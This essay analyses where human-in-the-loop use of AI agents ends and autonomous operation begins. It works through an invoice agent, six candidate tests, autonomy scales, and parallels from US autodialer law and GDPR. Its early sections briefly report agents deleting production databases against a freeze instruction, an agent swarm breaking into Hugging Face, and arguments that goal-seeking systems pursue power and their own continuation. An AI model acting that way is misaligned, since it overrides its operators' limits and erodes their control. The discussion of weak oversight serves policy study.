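# Where human-in-the-loop use of AI ends and autonomous operation begins

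## Why a rule against autonomous AI needs a boundary

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action and receives the result, until the task ends or something stops it. Its use is human-in-the-loop if a person decides at set points before it acts, and autonomous if it acts without those decisions. Since 2025, some researchers, campaigners and legislators have proposed limits on autonomous AI. One way to enforce a limit would be to design the model, or the servers that run it, not to work when no human is in control. That requires a test to tell the two kinds of use apart.

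### How an agent works

A language model by itself only produces text. When a company needs to pay a supplier, a chatbot can read the invoice and write that the company owes $4,200, but somebody in accounts then sends the money, whereas an agent sends it itself. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal article on how to halt such systems, also distinguishes agents from chatbots by their direct access to code, browsers and outside services, which lets an agent take actions that a chatbot would only describe.

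Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a study for the Australian government, break the loop into planning, acting and observing. For the invoice, the loop runs roughly as follows. The model receives an instruction and a list of the tools it may use. It writes a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format, to open the company's inbox. The software around the model, known as the harness, recognises the request, opens the inbox and feeds the contents back to the model as new input. The model compares the invoice with the purchase order and writes another tool call, this time to pay $4,200 into a certain account. The harness can then carry out the payment at once, or it can stop and show a person an "approve" button. Reid and colleagues treat such checkpoints as what governs an agent's autonomy, meaning how far it can decide on actions and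 execute them independently.

The model usually runs apart from the harness, on the provider's servers and software, called the serving stack. Each turn of the loop sends a request to the serving stack, which returns the model's output. The harness often runs on the customer's side, where the customer can change its settings, so the same model with the same tools can work under close supervision in one office and unattended in another. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, which grades agents on a five-level scale, treats autonomy as a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is.

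### Who wants limits, and why

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, argue that the risk to people grows with the control they hand over. In their account, humans decide which functions an ordinary multi-step agent has, and the system decides which to use, when and how. A fully autonomous agent writes and runs its own code beyond any constraints set in advance. They see many foreseeable harms from such agents and no clear benefit. For example, an agent given access to a bank account so that it can shop for its owner could also drain the account. They also cite a false alarm in 1980, when warning computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America and only human cross-checking exposed the error.

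Their evidence is a survey of product claims and earlier literature. It supports the general claim that ceding more control creates more ways for things to go wrong, but gives weaker support for any particular cut-off. The Straits Times' *AI pioneer calls for digital trails and clearer accountability for AI agents* (2026) describes two later incidents. In one, a coding agent deleted the entire production database of a software firm, PocketOS, and its backups, after the firm gave it broad access. In the other, an assistant from the software company Replit wiped a database in 2025 despite an instruction to freeze all changes. That instruction was correct, but it failed because nothing outside the model blocked the deletion.

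In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face itself. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, called autonomous action of this kind the central threat, according to The Straits Times' *‘Godfather of AI’ says humanity is ‘losing control’ of the technology*. But his remedy differs from that of Mitchell and colleagues. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that the danger comes from agency, the pursuit of goals by acting on the world. They argue that nobody knows how to specify a goal without loopholes, and that a more capable system will exploit a loophole more thoroughly. Staying in operation and gaining power also help with almost any goal, so a capable system that pursues goals will tend to seek both. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, from September 2026, Bengio traced the recent misbehaviour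 to how developers train models, and expected it to grow more severe with capability unless the training changes.

Bengio and colleagues propose instead a "Scientist AI", which would explain observations and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals of its own. It could also guard agents that others build, by computing the probability that a proposed action causes harm and blocking the action if the risk exceeds what people have agreed to tolerate. The guard could do this without a person present. Someone who shares Bengio's worry may therefore care little whether a person approves each action, since approval doesn't change the goals that training produced.

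*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes that AI systems combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence should need a national authority's approval before training. Systems that lack one of these properties could qualify for lighter liability. One such safe harbour covers "passive" AI, which has very little ability to take actions or work through complex tasks without direct human involvement. Aguirre counts a system as strongly autonomous if it performs many-step tasks "without significant human oversight", or if someone can easily make it do so. This definition includes financial trading bots but not GPT-4. An official with months to study a safety case could give "significant" and "easily" a workable meaning, but a rule enforced by a server that has to accept or reject a request within a second would require a more exact definition.

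Several of these proposals are conditional. Aguirre would allow more powerful and independent systems only after people have the scientific understanding and the institutions to build them safely. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), with more than 900 individual signatories, calls for review before development of highly autonomous systems "where controllability is not obvious". *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes a full mechanistic understanding of how agents behave over long tasks as far beyond current capabilities. A limit that lasts until people understand these systems might therefore have to work in ordinary commerce for years.

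Proposals in the US Congress draw the line elsewhere. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines its target by capability, covering systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could disempower humanity. *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist. The Stop Rogue AI Act would have the federal standards institute work out how organisations can find, track and control agents, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Senator Mark Warner's more permissive approach would create a registry of trusted agents and require them to operate like fiduciaries, according to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*. An opinion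 piece at Common Dreams comes closest to the present question by urging Congress to regulate what agents may do in the world as well as how intelligent they are.

Under most of these proposals, a regulator or developer would classify systems in advance. Refusing at the moment of use requires classifying the use instead, because the same model may operate under human control at one time and on its own at another.

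### The case against limits

Autonomy is a large part of what people pay for in an AI system. An invoice agent that needs a clerk for each payment saves little more than some typing. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), a University of Michigan working paper, gives the example of driverless taxis. They would be no use to the public if riders had to specify every action, and they must sometimes avoid an accident faster than anyone could be consulted. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) accepts that developers could in theory separate capability from agency, but expects the systems with the most impact to be fully autonomous agents.

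Human review also has limits. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) favours keeping people in the loop where mistakes do serious harm, as in finance or healthcare, but concedes that this is often impractical because decisions may come too quickly and reviewers tend to trust the system too much. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) makes a similar point about agents that take hundreds of decisions across a network, and adds that companies have strong economic reasons to stop paying for supervisors. Even an effective limit on autonomy would not remove every danger. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) supports restricting autonomy, but notes that a malicious user can do harm with a system that has very little autonomy, and that a well-meaning user can act on bad advice.

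A subtler objection is that a person who no longer approves each step may still be in charge. *Agentic Autonomy Levels* (Osmani, 2026) cites an analysis of about 400,000 sessions with Anthropic's coding agent, in which people made roughly 70% of the planning decisions while the model did about 80% of the execution. On this view, the human has moved from doing every step to choosing the direction. But the figures come from programming, which Reid and colleagues point out is unusual because software can check the results and errors surface quickly. A payment to the wrong account, by contrast, may go unnoticed until the real supplier complains.

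Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes an even broader argument, about competition. In a statement quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Amodei does want the pace to slow, and his remark is about AI development as a whole, so it bears only indirectly on whether a payment needs a reviewer.

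Together, these objections make a strong case against a rule that requires a human decision at every step, but a weaker one against a rule limited to consequential actions, which *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* itself suggests might require authorisation. The narrower rule would still need a boundary between human-in-the-loop use and autonomous operation, and a second one between consequential actions and other actions.

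### Where a refusal could sit

A developer could train a model to decline a tool call, or a whole task, when its input suggests that nobody is supervising. Some open-source projects already rely on similar behaviour. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026), a study of such projects' AI policies, found several that welcome contributions made with AI help but forbid fully autonomous agents. The policy of llama.cpp, a widely used program for running language models, includes a passage addressed to any "fully autonomous agent operating without human oversight". An agent that reads the passage must work out from the text available to it whether that description fits its own situation.

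The provider could instead put the refusal in the serving stack, where software would reject a request before the model runs or withhold the output afterwards. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the proposed act would require large developers to maintain the ability to stop a model from processing new requests, block suspicious accounts and disable individual capabilities. Officials would order these emergency measures after deciding that an incident had occurred. To enforce a standing rule against autonomous operation, however, the provider would have to apply such controls automatically to ordinary traffic.

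Approval takes place in the harness, where the clerk clicks a button. The model and the serving stack receive no information about the click unless the harness sends it.

Any test for autonomous operation will sometimes refuse use that a human controls and sometimes allow autonomous operation that the rule was meant to stop. Suppose, for illustration, that a provider handles 100,000 agent runs a day, that a person controls 90,000 of them, and that the provider's test errs 5% of the time in each direction. It will wrongly refuse 4,500 runs, about a third of its 14,000 refusals, and wrongly allow 500. A stricter threshold would catch some of those 500 but wrongly refuse more runs that a person controls. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed case does. To reduce both errors at once, the provider needs better information or a better boundary between the two kinds of use.

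A usable line has to meet three requirements:

- It is sharp. Two people who knew every fact about a run would place it on the same side.
- The refuser can observe it. The deciding facts reach the model or the serving stack before the action goes ahead.
- It tracks human control. On the permitted side, somebody is in a position to notice a bad action and stop it; on the forbidden side, nobody is.

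It is easy to make a boundary precise at the expense of relevance, or the reverse. "No more than ten tool calls since the last human message" is precise, and a server could count the calls if it knew which messages came from a human. But ten calls are enough to empty an account, and two hundred might only read old invoices. "Somebody reviewed the payment carefully" is much closer to what matters, but a server's records don't show whether the reviewer was careful, and two auditors could disagree about how much care is enough.

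### Six ways to pay an invoice

The invoice agent can serve as a test case for any proposed boundary. In this example, a company has given the agent access to the inbox, the purchase records and a tool that sends bank payments. The job stays the same in each version below, but the arrangement around it changes.

| Version | What the person does | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed payments | A clerk checks each invoice against the order, then approves or rejects it | Proposes one payment and waits |
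| Unread approvals | A clerk approves every payment without reading it | Proposes one payment and waits |
| Nightly run | A manager set up a schedule months ago | Starts at 2 a.m. and pays whatever is due |
| Backlog | A manager types "clear this month's backlog" and leaves for a meeting | Works through the invoices for hours, choosing the order and resolving discrepancies |
| Voice user | An accountant with a motor impairment directs the work by speech, through assistive software | Opens, fills in and sends payments on spoken instructions |
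| Two agents | An employee instructs an intake agent and never deals with the paying agent | The intake agent reads the invoices and tells the paying agent what to pay |

The first two versions can leave identical logs. The nightly run and the backlog both follow a human instruction, given months ago for the nightly run and perhaps an hour ago for the backlog. The accountant may be supervising more closely than anyone else in the table, yet software sends the payments to the bank without a human keystroke or mouse click. The paying agent has a user as *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines the word, because the definition covers any entity, human or AI, that makes the initial request.

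## Six ways to define autonomous operation

Software that blocks autonomous operation needs a yes-or-no test for each action an agent is about to take. Existing definitions of autonomy contain at least six candidate tests. In the list below, "yes" means the use is human-in-the-loop and "no" means it is autonomous.

1. Approval test: a person has approved this action.
2. Start test: a person started this run.
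3. Recency test: no more than a set time, or a set number of steps, has passed since a person last gave the agent any input.
4. Plan test: a person chose the plan, and the agent only carries it out.
5. Interruption test: a person can stop the action in time.
6. Effective-review test: a person would probably have stopped the action if it had been a bad one.

A program could in principle evaluate all six tests, given the right data. The data are much easier to get for some than for others, and each test fails in a different way.

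### Data and failures

The approval test needs a record that ties each action to a person's decision. A harness can produce one because it already holds the action back until somebody approves it. *HERA* (2026), an assessment of an agent that measures quantum devices, makes this kind of distinction. In the human-in-the-loop mode, the agent writes each block of measurement code and the operator runs it, while in the autonomous mode the agent runs the blocks itself. The distinction is clear but covers only measurements, because the agent runs its own analysis code in both modes. The test for the invoice agent also needs to be limited to certain actions, because a clerk who had to approve each opening of the inbox would soon go back to paying invoices by hand.

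Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, sort an agent's actions into twelve classes, largely by how easily someone can reverse them. A rule could require approval only for the irreversible classes, so an agent would need approval to move funds but not to open a ticket. Hsu and colleagues point out that, judged only by its actions, a fully autonomous agent that can only read is less risky than an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval.

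The approval test fails when the clerk clicks without reading, even if the right actions are listed. It also weakens when one click covers many actions. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), which documents deployed agents, records whether users give approval once or for all following actions. Approval for all following actions is a standing instruction, because it authorises actions the agent has not yet proposed.

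The start test classifies each run by whether a person, a timer or another program set it off, regardless of what happens afterwards. In *HERA*'s autonomous mode, the operator runs the setup and safety code and then grants the agent autonomy with an agreed phrase. Because a person starts the run, the start test would class this mode as human-in-the-loop, even though the researchers call it autonomous.

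The recency test needs a clock or a counter, and some way to tell a person's input from a program's. It also needs a limit. *Minimal Oversight* (2026) offers a way to calculate one from what it calls autonomy time, the expected time that a chain of agents can run without human intervention before the quality of its output falls below a set floor. In the simplest version of the model, quality declines at a constant average rate, with random fluctuations on top. The expected time is then

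T = B / μ

where B is the gap between the starting quality and the floor, and μ is the rate of decline. Suppose that the invoice agent handles 98% of invoices correctly, that the company will tolerate 95%, and that accuracy slips by half a percentage point a week as suppliers change their forms. The expected autonomy time is 3 / 0.5, or six weeks. But the calculation concerns average quality, so it offers no protection against a single forged invoice that arrives on the first night.

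The clock is also easy to reset. *HERA* counts almost any message, however minor, that the operator sends after granting autonomy as an intervention. This works well for measuring how much help an agent needed. In a recency test, though, it would let a clerk run an agent all day without the agent counting as autonomous, just by typing "ok" every half hour.

The plan test requires a record of the plan from before the run, to compare with what the agent then did. The operator of one undersea manipulator in the late 1970s entered the plan button by button (grip the nut, turn it, pull, and repeat if it resists), so it was clear who had chosen the steps. The user of a language-model agent usually supplies a goal, and the model works out most of the steps. In the coding sessions that Osmani cites, people made most but not all of the planning decisions, which suggests that the answer will often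 be a proportion. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* does not settle where long-term planning ends and short-term planning begins. A person can also choose every step and then not look at the results for a year. If the plan is to pay every invoice that quotes a valid order number, the agent will also pay forged invoices that quote one.

The interruption test is whether a person gets notice of an action early enough to react before it becomes irreversible. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) separates continuous real-time control, such as driving, from case-by-case decisions, such as insurance claims or warehouse orders. A driver may have a second to react, while a buyer might have hours to cancel a warehouse order.

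*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI in software security, also makes interruption central to what it calls supervision "on the loop". The agent acts alone within limits that a person set beforehand, and the person can halt it in real time and audits a sample of its work afterwards. The limits allow only reversible actions with bounded consequences, which is sensible because halting an agent does not reverse a payment it has already made. But a person who can interrupt the agent may never check what it is doing. For example, a manager might get a notification ten minutes before each payment and not read any of them.

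The effective-review test is the closest of the six to what people want from oversight, but its data are the hardest to get because it depends on what the clerk would have done if a payment had been bad. Hsu and colleagues suggest checking the approval logs for evidence such as how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal. A company could also occasionally plant wrong proposals, intercept them before they take effect, and count how many the reviewers catch. The results would change an agent's classification. If the software requires approval for every material action but the logs show that reviewers accept proposals reflexively, Hsu and colleagues move the agent up a tier, to the one for agents that handle the whole task and ask for help only when they are uncertain or meet a defined hazard. This method gives a rate for a group of reviewers over some weeks, but it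 cannot establish whether one of them was paying attention to a particular payment.

### The invoice agent under each test

The table below applies the tests to the six ways of paying an invoice. It assumes that the approval test covers only payments, that the recency limit is 30 minutes, and that nobody can recall a payment once the agent has sent it. It also assumes the clerk switches the agent on in the reviewed and unread versions, and the company set a fixed routine for those two and for the nightly run.

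| Version | Approval | Start | Recency | Plan | Interruption | Effective review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed payments | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unread approvals | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nightly run | No | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Backlog | No | Yes | Yes for 30 minutes, then no | No | No | No |
| Voice user | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Two agents | No | Depends | Depends | No | No | No |

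The careful clerk passes all six tests, and so does the accountant who works by voice, if a spoken instruction counts as approval. The tests give conflicting results for almost every other case. The clerk who approves payments unread passes every test except effective review. The nightly run passes only the plan test, because a manager decided what it should do, even if that was months ago. The backlog passes the start test for as long as it runs, but it passes the recency test only until the manager has been in the meeting for half an hour.

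With two agents, who started the run depends on what counts as a run. The employee started it if the whole chain is one run, but another agent did if the paying agent's work is a separate run. The recency test has the same gap, since it is unclear whether the employee's message counts as input to an agent the employee never deals with.

The approval and interruption columns are identical, but they would differ if the agent announced each payment to a clerk at a desk and sent it an hour later unless the clerk objected. The clerk could interrupt the payment in time but would not have approved it.

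The table assumes that every test is applied with perfect information, including what the clerk read and where the manager was. The results therefore differ because the tests use different kinds of human involvement as their criterion, and better logs would not remove those differences.

### Scales of automation

Engineers faced a similar problem long before language models, and they mostly answered it with scales. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of how people remotely control undersea vehicles and their manipulators, set out ten levels of automation. At the lowest level, the human does the whole job until handing it to the computer to carry out. At level 5, which corresponds to the approval test, the computer selects an action and carries it out if the human approves. At level 6, which corresponds to the interruption test, it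 selects an action and informs the human in plenty of time to stop it. At level 10, it decides whether to do the job at all and whether to tell the human.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the line from that scale to a later model by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, which divides a task into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Each function can have its own level of automation. In the version with reviewed payments, the invoice agent reads the inbox and compares invoices with orders by itself, but it only recommends a decision and cannot act without the clerk. Its level of automation therefore has to be described separately for each function. A rule about refusing payments mainly concerns acting, while the plan test concerns deciding.

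The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) advised the US Department of Defense to abandon levels of autonomy. The board, which advises the Secretary of Defense, had reviewed many studies funded by the department and found them "counter-productive" because they focused on the computer instead of its collaboration with the operator. It described autonomy as a continuum and noted that a system can be at more than one level at once, with a human in the loop for some functions and not for others. It recommended that designers state which functions fall to the person and which to the computer, and allow the division to change during a mission. The board's argument is a strong objection to giving a whole agent a single grade, but a weaker one to a test that covers one kind of action, such as sending money.

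### The five levels and the certificates

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang of the University of Washington nevertheless returned to levels, defining each by the user's role. The right-hand column below applies their scheme to the invoice agent.

| Level | User's role | The invoice agent at this level |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | The clerk runs the process and calls on the agent for single jobs, such as finding a purchase order |
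| L2 | Collaborator | The clerk and the agent share out the work, and the clerk can take over the agent's part at any time |
| L3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, but asks the clerk for guidance, such as which suppliers to pay first |
| L4 | Approver | The agent turns to the clerk only when it is stuck, needs a password, or wants sign-off on a consequential action |
| L5 | Observer | The clerk can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch |

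Feng, McDonald and Zhang describe the same model, with the same tools and request, at all five levels to show that autonomy is a design decision. A highly capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to act intentionally and which depends partly on the agent's tools. An agent that can use only a calculator has little agency, but it has high autonomy if it runs in the background all day without supervision.

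Other scales tie autonomy to capability. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria for agents, describes a scale by Morris and colleagues on which higher levels of autonomy become achievable as general capability grows. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) recommends that an organisation assess what an agent can do and use the result to inform, but not determine, how much autonomy it allows. It makes sense for a refusal rule to treat capability and autonomy separately, because a test of a model's capability gives the same result for every customer, however closely each one supervises the model.

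Feng, McDonald and Zhang propose applying their levels through autonomy certificates. A certificate would state the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. To get one, the developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", an argument backed by evidence that the agent behaves at the stated level and no higher. An outside body, which might be a government agency, a nonprofit or a company, would run its own private tests before issuing the certificate. A new tool or environment could invalidate the certificate, and the developer would then have to renew it. Developers and other agents could read the certificate in the agent's metadata.

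A serving stack could conceivably check such a certificate before it runs the model. But the certificate would describe how the agent behaves towards its user and include little about how the user behaves. An invoice agent certified at L4 would keep its certificate even if the clerk approved everything without reading it. Feng, McDonald and Zhang list meaningless rubber-stamping among the open questions for that level. They also observe that an L4 agent that can earn money after one simple approval carries similar risks to an L5 agent that can earn money alone.

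Their method for finding an agent's level also depends on a success threshold, T, that somebody has to choose. In an "assisted evaluation", the agent first attempts a set of tasks without help. If its success rate reaches T on all the main tasks, it counts as L5. Otherwise a standby user provides approvals, then guidance, then closer collaboration, until the agent reaches T. An agent that succeeds 92% of the time by itself is at L5 if T is 90%, but at a lower level if T is 95%. The level also depends partly on capability, because a better model may need less help and so move up a level even though its developer has not changed the user's role.

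### From a scale to a refusal

A scale of autonomy doesn't settle at which level a server should start refusing requests, so somebody has to choose a cutoff. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines five levels. A cutoff between L4 and L5 would catch very little, because an L5 agent by definition offers its user no involvement beyond the logs and the off-switch, and a developer could avoid the rule by adding a single approval button. A cutoff between L3 and L4 would catch far more, including an agent that passes the approval test by stopping for a clerk's signature before every payment.

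A dividing line drawn on one scale may not apply to another, even where the level numbers match. In *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025), a level 4 agent has continuous full autonomy, though a human can override it. At level 4 in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, the machine acts and people learn of it afterwards or not at all. That paper places the critical distinction lower, between level 2, where a person approves each action, and level 3, where a person sets limits in advance. A law against "level 4 agents" would need to specify which scale it used.

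Continuous measures leave the same choice open. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026), on agents for chemistry, proposes a human-intervention rate:

R = (mandatory human gates) / (consequential decisions)

Suppose the invoice agent makes 50 consequential decisions in an afternoon, 40 of them payments and 10 about discrepancies. If a clerk must approve every payment, R is 40/50, or 0.8. If the clerk must approve only the four payments above $10,000, R falls to 0.08. Neither value marks a boundary. The two ends of the scale are less arbitrary, but requiring R = 1 would mean putting a gate at every consequential decision, and excluding only R = 0 would allow a run with one gate in a thousand decisions.

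*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) counts human interventions instead, and reports the share of tasks an agent completes with at most k of them. When k is zero, this is the share it completes alone. The measure works well for comparing two agents on the same tasks. To turn it into a refusal rule, someone would have to choose k and decide whether a high score is a reason to refuse the agent, since an agent that can finish without help may still be closely supervised.

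### Vagueness and missing facts

Having to pick an arbitrary number is only a minor objection to a rule. There is no exact speed at which driving through a town becomes dangerous, and 51 kilometres an hour is hardly worse than 50, but a legislature can still set the limit at 50. Some safe drivers will be fined and some dangerous ones will stay within the limit, but everyone knows what the limit is, and a radar gun can measure whether a car is exceeding it.

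Several of the six tests use vague words that a number could replace. "Recently" can become "within the last 30 minutes", "in time" can become "with an hour's notice", and "probably" can become a catch rate above 50%. The plan test is harder to make precise with a number, because a plan can be detailed in some respects and open in others. A rule might instead list what a person must have decided, such as the payee, the amount and the date of a payment.

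However, an exact threshold can't be enforced if whoever applies the rule lacks the information to check it. One example is the rule "The clerk must read each invoice for at least 20 seconds." The server may have a record of the approval, if the harness reports it, and perhaps a record that the invoice was on the screen for 25 seconds. Neither shows that the clerk spent those seconds reading.

The rule could instead use a measurable standard, such as time on screen. That would make it enforceable, but clerks who know the rule can leave the invoice open without reading it. Planted errors are a better remedy because they provide new evidence of whether reviewers are reading. However, they require money and staff time, and they have to be run by the company that employs the clerk, which may not be the party that has to refuse.

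A test can be precise even when the facts needed to apply it are missing. The start test is almost entirely precise once a rule defines a run, and the approval test has little vagueness once the rule lists the actions that need approval. But a server that receives only a stream of requests may be unable to evaluate either, because a timer can send the same text as a person and a program can send the same approval as a clerk. For the recency test, the server can measure the minutes exactly but may be unable to identify who sent the message that started the clock. Effective review is both vague and hard to observe. Setting the required catch rate at 50% would remove the vagueness, but the server would still have no actual catch rate to compare with it.

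## How laws separate human decisions from automated ones

Courts and legislators were separating human decisions from automated ones long before anyone proposed limits on AI agents. US telephone law depended for years on whether a person had intervened in a call, but since 2021 it has depended on a feature of the equipment. In the European Union, the United Kingdom and California, data protection laws make the distinction based on how much a person contributed to a decision.

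### Clerks who clicked to dial

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 forbids most calls to mobile phones from an "automatic telephone dialing system", or autodialer, unless the recipient has agreed to them. The Act defines an autodialer as equipment with the capacity to store or produce telephone numbers "using a random or sequential number generator" and to dial them. In 2003 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which issues rules under the Act, described an autodialer's basic function as dialling numbers "without human intervention". Many courts adopted that phrase as the test, although it does not appear in the Act.

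Human Call Initiator, a product from the call-centre software maker LiveVox, fitted this test. A debt collector uploaded a list of numbers, and the software showed them to a clerk known as a "clicker agent". When the clerk clicked a box, the software dialled. If somebody answered, the clerk passed the call to a "closer agent", who spoke to the person.

In *Collins v. National Student Loan Program* (2018), a student loan agency had called Maurice Collins 206 times in nine months, and had continued after he asked it to stop. It used software that placed each call when a clerk clicked. Collins argued that the click was not "meaningful" intervention, since the software chose each number and the clerk had no button to decline or skip it. The federal district court for New Jersey conceded that the clerk's part might seem minimal, but held that the click was enough to keep the system from being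 an autodialer. It cited seven earlier decisions that supported this view.

A federal court in California went the same way in *Michele Ammons v. Diversified Adjustment Service, Inc.*, where a collector had placed 77 calls in 73 days. Ammons argued that the system included an unnecessary person to avoid liability. The collector itself presented evidence that LiveVox had deliberately designed the product to need a human for every call. The court held that the reason for the design did not matter, because a system that cannot dial by itself is not an autodialer. The appeals court for the region had ruled in 2018 that equipment could be an autodialer "even if the system must be turned on or triggered by a person", but the judge distinguished turning on a system from clicking before each call. In terms of the six tests, the calls counted as human because a person approved each action rather than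 only starting the run.

In Ammons's case, the clicker agent checked that a closer agent was free before launching a call, and the software did not use an algorithm to predict when one would be. But neither the check nor the click required anyone to consider whether Ammons should get a fourth call that day, and the clicker agent had no "reject" button, unlike the clerk who approves invoices unread.

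The courts also had to decide what "capacity" meant. In 2015 the FCC extended it to anything a device could do if its software were changed. A federal appeals court struck this down in 2018 because it would have made every smartphone an autodialer, and other courts then considered only what a system could do without such changes. According to *Defendant's Calling System Ruled Not an Autodialer*, a commentary by the law firm Manatt, a judge in Florida had already rejected the argument that a collector might hire programmers to rewrite LiveVox's code and remove the clerks, calling that a "pointless endeavor".

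This reasoning is harder to apply to AI agents, because removing the approval step from a harness may take only a change of settings. A rule against every agent that could run without approval would cover nearly all of them, much as the FCC's definition covered smartphones. A rule based only on an agent's current settings would let a company comply and then switch approvals off later the same day.

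### Facebook v. Duguid

In 2014 Noah Duguid began receiving texts from Facebook warning that someone had tried to log in to an account linked to Duguid's number. Duguid had never had a Facebook account, and the number may have belonged to a previous user. Facebook's software sent these texts automatically to numbers in a database. Duguid sued, and an appeals court let the lawsuit proceed, reasoning that equipment that stores numbers and dials them automatically is an autodialer.

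The US Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in *Facebook, Inc. v. Duguid* (2021). The Court read "using a random or sequential number generator" as applying to storing numbers as well as producing them. Facebook's system used no such generator for either task, so it was not an autodialer. The Court added that Duguid's reading would cover almost every modern mobile phone and could make ordinary owners liable for $500 or more each time they used speed dial or an automatic text reply.

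Duguid replied that ordinary phones are not automatic because they need human intervention to dial. The Court answered in a footnote that "all devices require some human intervention", such as setting a phone to answer texts while its owner is busy or telling a computer to start dialling at random. The justices declined to read the Act as requiring them to decide "how much automation is too much".

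The footnote is a good objection to the phrase "human intervention", which does not specify when the person has to intervene. The courts that examined LiveVox's product had agreed because a person clearly had to click before every call. The phrase gives less guidance about a system that a person sets up once. Troutman Pepper's *Human Intervention Still Answers the Call* (2021) discusses a company that uploaded a list of numbers, wrote a message and scheduled it to go out to everyone on the list. The paper describes this as having all the hallmarks of human intervention. However, the process resembles the nightly invoice run more than a clerk clicking. A rule that specified when a person must act would avoid much of this difficulty. The Court did not need to write one because the Act already contained a technical criterion.

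### What the narrower test left uncovered

Most businesses call or text from existing lists, as the law firm Crowell & Moring pointed out after the ruling, and doing so doesn't require a number generator. Eric Troutman, a lawyer who defends callers, concluded in *FACEBOOK IS OUT!* that companies could probably now use most predictive dialers to call mobile phones without consent, even for marketing. A predictive dialer places calls automatically, timing them so that a staff member is likely to be free when somebody answers. The NCLC (2022), a consumer law organisation, objected that recipients would have no right to stop such automated calls and texts.

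Later cases narrowed this technical definition further. In *Borden v. eFinancial, LLC* (2022), an insurance marketer allegedly used a sequential number generator to choose the order in which it texted people on its list. David Borden argued that this met the definition, citing another footnote in the Supreme Court's opinion about a device that picks numbers at random from an existing list. The appeals court held that the generator must create the telephone numbers themselves.

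The Institute for Legal Reform (2021), a business lobby, counted 975 federal lawsuits under the Act in the six months before the ruling and 674 in the six months after it, a fall of 31%. The count does not show how much of the drop the ruling caused. The drop was smaller than some had predicted, partly because much of the Act survived. Callers still need consent to use a recorded or artificial voice on a mobile phone, and telemarketers still have to respect the national Do Not Call registry. Some states also have autodialer laws with their own definitions. Ammons had also sued under a debt collection law that forbids repeated calls intended to harass. Courts can infer that intent from the number and pattern of the calls, so having a clerk click to place each call does not help a collector under that law.

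The ruling also removed the legal advantage of using LiveVox's clerks. In August 2021, according to the National Law Review, a federal court in New York held that the click-to-dial product might be an autodialer after all, because the defendant's motion had not addressed the number generator. Courts still decide such cases on the evidence. In January 2026, TCPAWorld's *NICE WIN!* (2026) reported a new victory for a debt collector that used LiveVox's manual-click system, after the plaintiff failed to produce evidence of an autodialer.

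### Laws that look at the quality of involvement

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. It must then provide safeguards, which normally include ways to get a human to intervene and to contest the result.

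The word "solely" seems to allow the same solution as LiveVox's, in which an employee signs whatever the computer produces. The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a related problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA case after the German credit agency involved. SCHUFA scores how likely people are to repay a loan. A woman who had been refused a loan asked how her score was calculated, and SCHUFA withheld the details as a trade secret. It added that its clients, such as banks, made the decisions.

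The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have had to give an explanation, and the bank generally could not have given one. The Court said this would create a risk of companies circumventing Article 22.

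This reasoning makes it harder to avoid the law by adding a person at the last step. But the Court set no percentage for "strongly" and did not examine how carefully bank staff reviewed applications. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, noted that the Court relied on the German court's description of what lenders did with the scores.

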